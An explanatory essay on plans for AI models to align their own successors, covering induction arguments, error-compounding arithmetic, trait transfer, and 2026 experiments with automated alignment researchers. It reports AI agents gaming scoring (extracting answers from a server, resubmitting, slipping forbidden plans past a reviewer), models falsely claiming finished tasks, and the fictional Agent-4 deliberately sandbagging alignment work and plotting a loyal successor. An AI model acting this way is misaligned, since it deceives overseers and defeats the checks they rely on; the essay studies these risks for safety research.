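After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They called it a "straight-shot" laboratory, with safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. They wanted to work on safety and capabilities together, without pressure to release products along the way. Leike's plan also ends in superintelligence, but it relies on people learning from a series of models they build and use before then.

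Sutskever and Leike also differed over what an AI should want. During the Superalignment project, Sutskever kept asking the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for a mathematical definition of love and goodness, and wanted to know whether a model loves humanity. Leike was content to start with a model that did honest research and left the larger questions to people.

Sutskever revised his view of the direct route in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine a very powerful AI until they see one. He still saw merit in building superintelligence away from the market, and he suggested aiming for an AI that cares about sentient life. Safe Superintelligence's chief executive has since joined senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in asking the US government to support an international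 effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

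## Aligning the next model in place of proving self-improvement safe

In Leike's plan, developers reach superintelligence through a series of models, each of which helps them train and check the next. The tiling agents that MIRI described in 2013 had to prove that they could trust the successors they built. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a large neural network, so Leike's plan needs some other reason to expect good behaviour to last from one model to the next.

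### The induction argument

Mathematicians often use induction to prove that a statement is true of every positive whole number. They show that it is true of 1, and that whenever it is true of one number, it is also true of the next.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post titled in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to AI. People first build AI systems that could replace the most trustworthy humans. Those systems build a slightly more capable successor that is just as trustworthy, which then does the same. No model has to align one vastly smarter than itself, so the task "does not obviously become much harder" as the models improve. It might become easier, since an AI may understand another AI's internal workings better than a person can.

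The first part of the argument needs one aligned model, which people have the best chance of checking because it is close to their own level. But *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that developers increasingly leave such checks to AI auditors, and that a recent benchmark found these auditors largely fail against models trained to resist them.

The second part needs more than an aligned model at each step. Suppose model 3 is completely honest and works hard on model 4, but model 4 has a fault that neither model 3 nor the developers can see. The chain has then failed even though nobody misbehaved. So each model must also be skilled enough at alignment to produce an aligned successor that can do the same.

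Training the first model is also a step of this kind, with people in place of the earlier model, so a method that worked at every step would work there too. Anyone who finds the first model hard to align therefore needs a reason to expect later steps to go better. One reason is that a model resembles its successor far more than a person resembles either, and another is that it can read millions of pages of test results. A reason to expect the opposite is that people can still judge much of the work at the first step, but depend more and more on the previous model's judgement at later steps.

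### Tests in place of proofs

A tiling agent could read its successor's program and the goal written into it. Developers can't read a language model that way, so they have to infer its goals from its behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit several goals.

Training a successor produces a separate network, so developers still have the old model. They can compare the two and go back to the old one if the new one is worse.

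Testing a model instead of proving it safe avoids the Löbian obstacle, but tests cover only a sample of cases. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases of the same kind. A model that answers ten million requests a day could then fail up to about 10,000 times a day. No safe test can include the case that matters most, in which the model really could take control and get away with it. Pu and colleagues point out that the formal results on self-modification are also conditional, because they hold only for idealised agents. It is still unknown whether anything similar holds for systems built on language models over many updates.

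People may also still be able to intervene. If the methods that aligned one model fail on the next, developers might be able to fix the problem with a month of tinkering, but only if they notice the failure while the new model is too weak, or too closely watched, to stop them.

### A chain of four agents

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows such a chain at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company adopts the plan that Leike and Sutskever announced in 2023. It plans to align a model called Agent-3 with existing methods, verify the result and then use Agent-3 to align Agent-4.

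Agent-2 is mostly aligned but tends to flatter people. Its successor, Agent-3, tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain. It is honest about well-defined machine learning tasks because researchers can recognize dishonest answers there and train against them. On philosophical questions, it tells users what they want to hear. The staff catch it fabricating data less often as training goes on, so it has become either more honest or better at lying.

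The verification does not establish whether Agent-3 has absorbed the company's principles, will act differently when circumstances change, or is plotting and waiting for its chance, because its behaviour fits all three explanations. Most of the few people who know about Agent-3 believe the first, and work on Agent-4 goes ahead.

Agent-3 has no hostile aims and more or less tries to align Agent-4, but it fails for much the same reasons as the staff did. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge are unwilling to give up performance for safety. Training mostly rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks, and Agent-4 comes to treat everything else as an annoying constraint. By September 2027 one copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. Agent-3 understands Agent-4's internal language no better than people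 understand Agent-3's.

This scenario is fiction, and the AI Futures Project calls its account of the agents' minds speculation, but it helps show where the induction argument could fail. The argument assumes small steps, but Agent-4 is far more capable than the model that checks it. It also assumes that each model is aligned before that model starts work on the next, whereas OpenBrain continues after an inconclusive check. The story also depends on the agents thinking in a form that people cannot read. According to the scenario, people would notice misalignment much more easily if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English.

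### What a 2% risk adds up to

Suppose each step has a 2% chance of producing a misaligned successor, the steps are independent, and a misaligned model never has an aligned successor. The chance that ten steps all succeed is then 0.98^10, or about 82%. For 50 steps, it is about 36%. Nobody knows the real risk, and the result depends as much on the other assumptions as on the 2%.

| Assumptions about ten steps | Chance that the last model is aligned |
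|---|---|
| Each step fails 2% of the time, independently | 82% |
| The steps get harder, with a 2% risk at the first, 4% at the second and 20% at the tenth | 31% |
| There is a 2% chance of one flaw that ruins every step, and no other risk | 98% |
| Each step fails 2% of the time, but each later step has a 50% chance of repairing a misaligned model | 96% |
| The same, except that no later step can find or repair half of the failures | 89% |

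The 31% shows how much the induction argument owes to the claim that the task does not become much harder.

Blind spots that all the models share can help or harm, depending on where they are. If the only risk is one flaw common to every step, the chain has one chance to fail instead of ten, so it succeeds 98% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, no later model notices the flaw, and the developers receive ten reports that show no problem.

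Shared blind spots do more damage among the checks within a single step. Suppose training goes wrong one time in five and a checker misses a tenth of the bad models, so the risk per step is 2%. A second checker that also misses a tenth, independently of the first, would cut that risk to 0.2% and raise the chain's chance of success to 98%. If the second checker is a copy of the first, it will probably miss the same models, and the chain's chance of success will stay near 82%.

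Repair is plausible because every designer in the chain has a reason to attempt it. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that in any chain of designers, each will try to limit copying errors in the goals it passes on. But a designer that copies its goals faithfully also copies any mistakes in them, which is why Christiano wanted each AI in the chain to be corrigible.

Developers could also take smaller steps, which make each successor easier to check but give the chain more chances to fail. Suppose they replace ten steps, each with a 2% risk of failure, with 20 steps of half the size. If halving a step halves its risk, the chain is no safer. If it cuts the risk to a quarter, the chain survives 90% of the time. If most of the risk comes from doing a training run at all, regardless of step size, each smaller step might still carry a 1.5% risk, and the chain would survive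 only 74% of the time.

Another remedy is to limit the total chance of error across the whole chain. Pu and colleagues describe rules for accepting updates that give each attempt a share of a fixed total error probability. If developers allow a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a bad model at the first step, 0.5% at the second, 0.25% at the third and so on, the total never exceeds 2%, however long the chain. The tests must get stricter at each step. To rule out a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 cases, developers need about 4,600 tests with no misbehavior at the first step and about 10,800 at the tenth. This protects them against an unlucky sample of tests, but not against a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it.

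### Traits that pass through training data

A model can help train its successor by writing training examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such examples can pass on traits that no reader would see in them. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes developed a preference for cats too. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also appeared in a smaller open model.

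Researchers dispute how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, a successor that goes through full training might be less susceptible.

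A student can also learn a different trait from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. Early in training, students took on related colours to a similar degree, but later a different shade could overtake the teacher's own and stay ahead. Colour preferences are very different from values, but if a model that cared about honesty trained a successor that learned to avoid complaints instead, the successor would likewise have learned a related but different trait.

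Commercial models also inherit traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned only from example answers, many of them written by a teacher model. It showed three traits that other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. By swapping parts of Gemini's training with those of an open model, Olmo, they traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher, while negative emotion depended less on the teacher.

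Removing the bad examples often fails to fix this. Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts where dropping the examples left both traits in place, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts removed the traits. They still don't know which examples carry the traits. So in a chain of models, developers can't make up for a flawed model *n* just by filtering what it writes. The same mechanism can also help developers, since a good habit trained into one model becomes easier to pass on.

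### Traits that spread because they earn reward

Developers also train successors by reinforcement learning, and the previous model often does the grading. In biology, the Price equation describes how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form, the change depends on how strongly the trait covaries with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) replaces reproductive success with reward. Its experiments on a small simulated learner kept the reward rule fixed and varied only how common a trait was at the start and how closely it was associated with the quality that earned reward. The trait spread when it accompanied quality and declined when it accompanied poor work.

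A habit can therefore spread even though nobody meant to reward it. If confident-sounding answers are right slightly more often, training that rewards only correct answers will also make a model sound more confident. If a habit appears in 1% of answers and each round of training raises its odds by 1%, it will appear in half of them after about 460 rounds.

Developers may be able to forecast some of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related equation from population genetics, which uses how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning starts and how much reward it earns. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation's predictions of the gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. These were gains in qualities the developers had chosen to score, which would not include a hidden aim.

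Alignment researchers worry most about reward-seeking, a trait in which a model cares about whatever the grader likes and not about the task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks. Guessing what the grader wants, for example, helps in both coding tests and negotiations, unlike a trick for passing one kind of coding test. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to take over.

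Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

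If model *n* grades model *n* + 1, a reward-seeking successor learns to get high grades from model *n* without sharing its values. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is in this position and knows exactly how to look good to Agent-3.

Training can also spread good traits on purpose. OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for truthfulness, corrigibility and similar traits in realistic scenarios, and it improved on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models, where the improvement extended to subjects the training didn't cover and held up better when prompts pushed the model to adopt a bad persona. The results were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

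### Following a whole line of successors

Results about a single step don't settle what happens over many steps. Pu and colleagues ask when requirements that each update meets separately will still hold after the updates are combined. Two updates could each be safe alone and still conflict, for example if both rely on the same memory or set of permissions.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrote another agent's instructions to make it better at coding. Some of the practice tasks used security certificates that no independent authority had signed, so the first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean ones. They note that evidence of repair across successors is limited, so the 50% chance of repair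 in the table above is a guess.

A system that writes its own tests tends to build its own mistakes into them. In another case that Pu and colleagues describe, researchers let an evaluator change along with the system it judged and removed its fixed reference points, and one of its measures then gave a passing result almost every time. Pu and colleagues recommend running the old and new evaluators on the same frozen models and comparing both with a reference that the system can't influence. Such care is still rare, and of 26 studies that claimed to improve a system's way of improving itself, only four compared the earlier and later versions from the same starting point and with the same budget.

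In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift directly. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer 189 questions in coding, mathematics and general truthfulness. A program scored each answer and asked the model for a better one, for up to 20 cycles. A "goal drift index" compared each answer with the model's first answer. Meaning made up 38% of the index, the overall distribution of answers 29%, layout 21% and vocabulary 12%. The loop stopped if the index passed 0.44 or the answer broke every rule the researchers had set.

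Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. Scores rose by 18.3% on code and 16.8% on mathematics, with no broken rules, but by only 3.8% on truthfulness. The truthfulness answers broke rules 170 times, and in 91 of those cases the model had made something up. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the loop without their safeguards, so the results don't show how much the safeguards contributed.

The experiment is also quite different from one model training another, because the loop changed the prompts but not the model's weights. The index measures how far the answers have moved, not the model's goals. Changing only "unsafe" to "safe" in a long safety report would barely raise it. And because the comparison is always with the starting model, a model that was misaligned from the beginning would show no drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this last limit. They also doubt that human oversight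 would remain effective with very capable or deceptive systems, and call their method "necessary but insufficient".

### A misaligned model also needs a successor

A misaligned model that wants to shape the future also faces an alignment problem, because the model that replaces it may not share its goals. Its developers failed to give it the goals they intended, and it may fail in the same way with its successor. Knowing its own goals does not tell it which of its weights produce them. It also has to work in secret, with less feedback than its developers had.

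The model's one advantage over them is that some training process has already produced its goals, so a similar process might produce those goals again. If traits pass through example answers as they did in Gemini, the model could pass on its goals just by writing the examples. A successor with the same goal is enough if that goal is some state of the world, but it is a rival if each model's goal is its own survival.

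In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 plans to build Agent-5 so that it serves Agent-4 while appearing to follow OpenBrain's principles. Agent-4 does most of its work as instructed, but it deliberately does poor work on the small share of alignment research that might expose it and on research that would lead to its replacement.

Agent-4's secrecy helps to expose it. Agent-3 discovers that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them do better on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to fail. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover, though the probes sometimes give false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

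The scenario then splits into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain slows down, the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down (AI Futures, 2026, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*). It can still do so because Agent-4 has not yet built Agent-5.

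## What automated alignment researchers have done, and where checking fails

Leike's plan depends on a model that can do useful alignment research. Anthropic published two tests of that ability in 2026, using copies of Claude that it calls automated alignment researchers. In the experiment reported in April, they looked for ways to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In the August experiment, they trained other models to lie less, flatter less and avoid eight other faults.

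### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, takes up the problem from OpenAI's 2023 experiment, in which a large model learned from a small model's partly wrong labels. Here the teacher and student were both small open models, though the student had about eight times as many weights. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers scored it as in 2023, from 0 if it did no better than its teacher to 1 if it matched a copy of itself trained on correct labels.

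Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem at once. Each had its own computing environment and a vague starting hint, such as examining the student's internals or giving some training examples more weight. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned only a score. Otherwise they chose their own ideas and experiments. When the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow, the agents did worse, because they could no longer run a quick test before starting a long experiment.

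Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was not quite equal, because the researchers were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts at the same test.

Results on other subjects are therefore better evidence. The winning method scored 0.94 when the student judged answers to maths problems and 0.47 when it judged code, still twice the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths and made the student worse on code.

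Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct. Suppose the teacher labels A as the answer people prefer, and its labels are right 60% of the time on questions of this kind. The untrained student gives B an 80% chance of being the preferred answer. If the two estimates are independent, combining them gives A a 27% chance, so the method changes the label to B before training.

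Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's commercial models. The gain was half a point, which could be chance. Claude's leanings on that data were too weak to correct many labels. If the teacher picks A and the student gives B only a 52% chance, A keeps a 58% chance and the teacher's label stands, right or wrong. The researchers suspect they drew out Claude's leanings badly, since they only asked it to pick A or B without reasoning first. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report lists others that scored higher, and the researchers tried only this one on Claude.

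The agents also cheated in ways nobody on the team had predicted. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would submit its predictions twice, changing only one answer, and keep the version that scored higher. It repeated this for the five questions it was least sure of. Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

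### Ten faults that a benchmark can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the work from one problem to ten kinds of misbehaviour. They chose kinds that public tests already measure, so that they could judge whether a fix worked by its score rather than by opinion.

| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
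| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
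| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the way someone measures a goal instead of doing what they want |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, described it in a short paper, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model, and the agent began again.

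The score is again the share of a gap that a method closes, here the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the test scores, which penalises uneven gains. Closing 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If any test shows no improvement, the geometric mean is zero.

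The agents were not allowed to copy answers from Claude or any other stronger model, or to train on the test questions. To enforce these rules, another copy of Opus 4.8 read each program before it ran. The agents had to finish each paper before they saw the result, so they could not make up an explanation afterwards. The scoring program also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

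The agents reduced all ten faults, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then tried the leading method for each fault on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It beat the untrained model every time, though even a slight improvement would have been enough. More persuasively, the selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. For almost every fault and conversation length, the treated models also did better on Petri, a tool in which one AI draws another into difficult situations, which the researchers had not used to choose the methods. The gains did not carry over in this way when the agents worked against only one benchmark.

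### How the agents compared with experienced researchers

Twenty-eight people had up to eight hours to propose a method. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

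On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. These averages overstate the agents' lead, because their best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also never learned how their ideas had performed and could not improve them, whereas the agents tested about 150 methods for each fault.

Testing so many methods raises the best score even if none is better than the rest. Suppose every method really closes 50% of the gap, and noise in the scoring typically moves a result by five points either way. The best of 150 attempts would score about 63%, and the best of four would score about 55%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. An agent cost about $4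 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

The agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs where they began from a researcher's proposal. But they still depended on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique, in which a model learns from its own answers that resist flattery. Without an initial literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though this comparison used only one run of each kind.

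### One Claude model trains another

The test closest to Leike's plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to its 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults together. It could write training data but not invent new training methods.

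In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best one had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic calls the new procedure about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual one, but the usual one has to deal with far more than ten faults.

This experiment had no separate final test. Sonnet 5 worked to raise the Petri score and the researchers chose the winner by that same score, so 65% is again the best of many attempts. The result still shows that a model can do useful alignment training on a slightly stronger successor when somebody has already decided what to measure.

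Chen and colleagues also do not know whether the gains would last if the model then went through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, as commercial models normally do. They warn that some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only after days of independent work. Half-hour training runs let five agents test about 150 methods in two days. If each test needed a two-day run, the same equipment would allow only five tests in that time. Progress on alignment might then fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

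A copy of Opus 4.8 also read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. The researchers think they caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to write its intentions into its reasoning. They don't expect this to hold for every future model, and an agent more strongly driven to raise its score could tamper with the scoring.

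### The judgement that the next model is safe

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that success on measurable faults will extend to the rest of the job. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They leave aside two familiar ways for the plan to fail, which are that the agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it. They worry about honest agents whose research is convincing and wrong. Their argument has this form:

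1. Automated alignment research has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. The resulting errors will be systematic, and people will find them harder to spot in AI research than in human research.
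4. People can't safely discover these errors by releasing the model and seeing what happens.
5. So agents must do these tasks well the first time, and nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to.

The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. If developers give each of many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming. Even a thousand good experiments don't produce such an estimate until someone judges what they mean together.

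One hard-to-supervise task is judging what a test result implies about the real danger. Since no safe test can offer a model a real chance to take over, developers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and readings of models' internal activity. Experts may disagree about how strongly a good result on a substitute indicates safety, and later experiments may never settle who was right. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments eventually forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks that kind of correction, because the decisive experiment could be a catastrophe.

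### Ten papers that share one mistake

Another hard task is combining evidence that shares weaknesses. Suppose developers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000.

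Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests depend on the same false assumption, which would let any schemer pass all of them. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher than before. Another ninety papers of the same kind would hardly change it. Even if every paper reported its results correctly, an assessment that treated the papers as independent would be badly wrong.

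Agents that run on the same weights and learned from the same data share more assumptions than human researchers do. Agents can also write far more papers than people can read, which makes the connections between papers harder to trace. Developers could ask an agent to pick out the most important papers, but then they would have to trust its choice.

### Why reviewers may miss AI errors

Training agents to win human approval can make the remaining mistakes harder to see. Suppose agents write 100 flawed papers and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training removes only the kinds of flaws reviewers notice, the next batch has only 20 flawed papers, but reviewers catch none of them.

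Automated researchers may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers would not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Models can pick up much subtler clues, such as who wrote a text. Solutions for aligning a superintelligence might also depend on concepts that people cannot understand at all.

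Today's errors are often easier to catch. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. People could detect this behavior because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody has such an answer key for alignment research.

The claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones is a prediction, and the April experiment gives it limited support. The agents' tricks surprised everyone on the team, but the researchers recognised them once they looked. The fourth premise is strongest for a model that could do irreparable harm. Companies have released weaker models, seen them misbehave and changed their training, so some feedback exists. Bowkis and colleagues accept that developers can test their methods on weaker models, but doubt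 that the methods will still work on systems smarter than people.

They see two ways to train agents for the hard tasks. The first is to train on a similar task that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent would learn to predict the wrong thing.

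Scalable oversight might help instead by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, as in Christiano's iterated amplification. But some of the pieces would still be matters of opinion, and someone would have to combine them. A person can roughly combine ten facts about a transit design without working out how they depend on one another, but the ten papers on scheming show why that would not be good enough for a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing possible remedies on finished research projects that a model has not seen and whose answers are already known.

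### What the August result leaves untouched

Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided the part that is hard to supervise, citing Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason why benchmarks are a safer place to start. People chose the ten faults, picked the tests and decided what counted as a loss of general ability. The agents then searched for methods that raised the scores. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that AI can do this search, but almost no evidence about the second premise.

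It is slightly more informative about the third. Gains on one set of tests carried over to unseen tests, larger models and open-ended conversations, so the agents had not simply learned the quirks of a few benchmarks. But these tests are still substitutes for a model's behaviour in the world, and an error common to all of them would have gone unnoticed. The checker that looked for cheating was also a copy of the model it checked, so it could share that model's blind spots, a risk that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

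Success with such methods can also weaken the evidence for a safety assessment. Developers use Petri to find out how a model behaves, but once an agent has spent 60 hours raising a model's Petri score, a good score is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. She adds that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

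### Three kinds of alignment work

Whether automated alignment research is close depends on which part of the work people mean. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, separates three:

| Kind of work | Example | How near automation is |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Find which training methods raise a given alignment score | Near, and partly here for faults with good tests |
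| Conceptual research | Decide what alignment means and how to measure it | Harder, because nothing clearly signals progress |
| Direct alignment work | Check a particular model's training data, or grade its behaviour during training | Partly here, since AI already does much of the grading |

Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, although in practice the same people usually design a benchmark and run the experiments. By that classification, people did the conceptual part of both 2026 Anthropic experiments before the agents started. The agents did empirical research, and Sonnet 5 also did direct work on Opus 4.8. Wen and colleagues came to a similar view from their own experience, writing that the main bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

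He does not think anyone needs to speed up the automation of empirical research, because it requires nearly the same skills as research that makes AI more capable, and companies are pursuing those anyway. People can help by preparing better measures for the agents to optimize. A bad measure could be worse than none, because developers might one day be better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. A model tuned to the best available score would then turn out worse than one trained by their best judgement.

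Cotton-Barratt thinks automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the whole problem, because a system that could do this research well could also work out how to automate everything else and how far to trust the results. In the meantime, empirical and direct work might keep each generation of models safe enough to avoid disaster. Direct work could in principle produce entirely safe systems, but he thinks people would struggle to be confident of this without better concepts. Each new model would be a test of whether the old techniques still worked.

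He also describes a more ambitious kind of direct work, in which an AI takes part in its own training. The AI would need to care about being aligned and be honest with itself, though its values could still be imperfect. It would reflect on each change to itself instead of simply being pushed towards a higher score. As with Christiano's basin of attraction, this works only if the model starts out close enough to the goal, which developers would find hard to confirm.

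### Can people trust present models with the job?

An agent doing research usually has a grader, such as a benchmark or a reviewer. In Apollo Research and OpenAI's experiment on o3, Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of the model sided more with their grader. A researcher with that tendency would aim for whatever its reviewers approve, so errors would build up where reviewers don't look. Those versions had no safety training, so the finding shows a pressure that developers have to counteract, not how released models behave.

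Anthropic has found that some ways of counteracting bad habits work much better than others. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits.

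This is a warning for automated researchers, because the quickest way for an agent to raise a score is to train on examples that resemble the test. Chen and colleagues forbade such training and used several tests for each fault. But the problem also affects the agents, since developers need to know whether good behaviour in training will continue when the agents do research. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to Lindsey, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

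Anthropic produces something like the overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its case on misalignment from a series of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports the second claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument.

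One limit Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones would become less reliable at the same time. A shared weakness of this kind made the ten good papers in the example above misleading.

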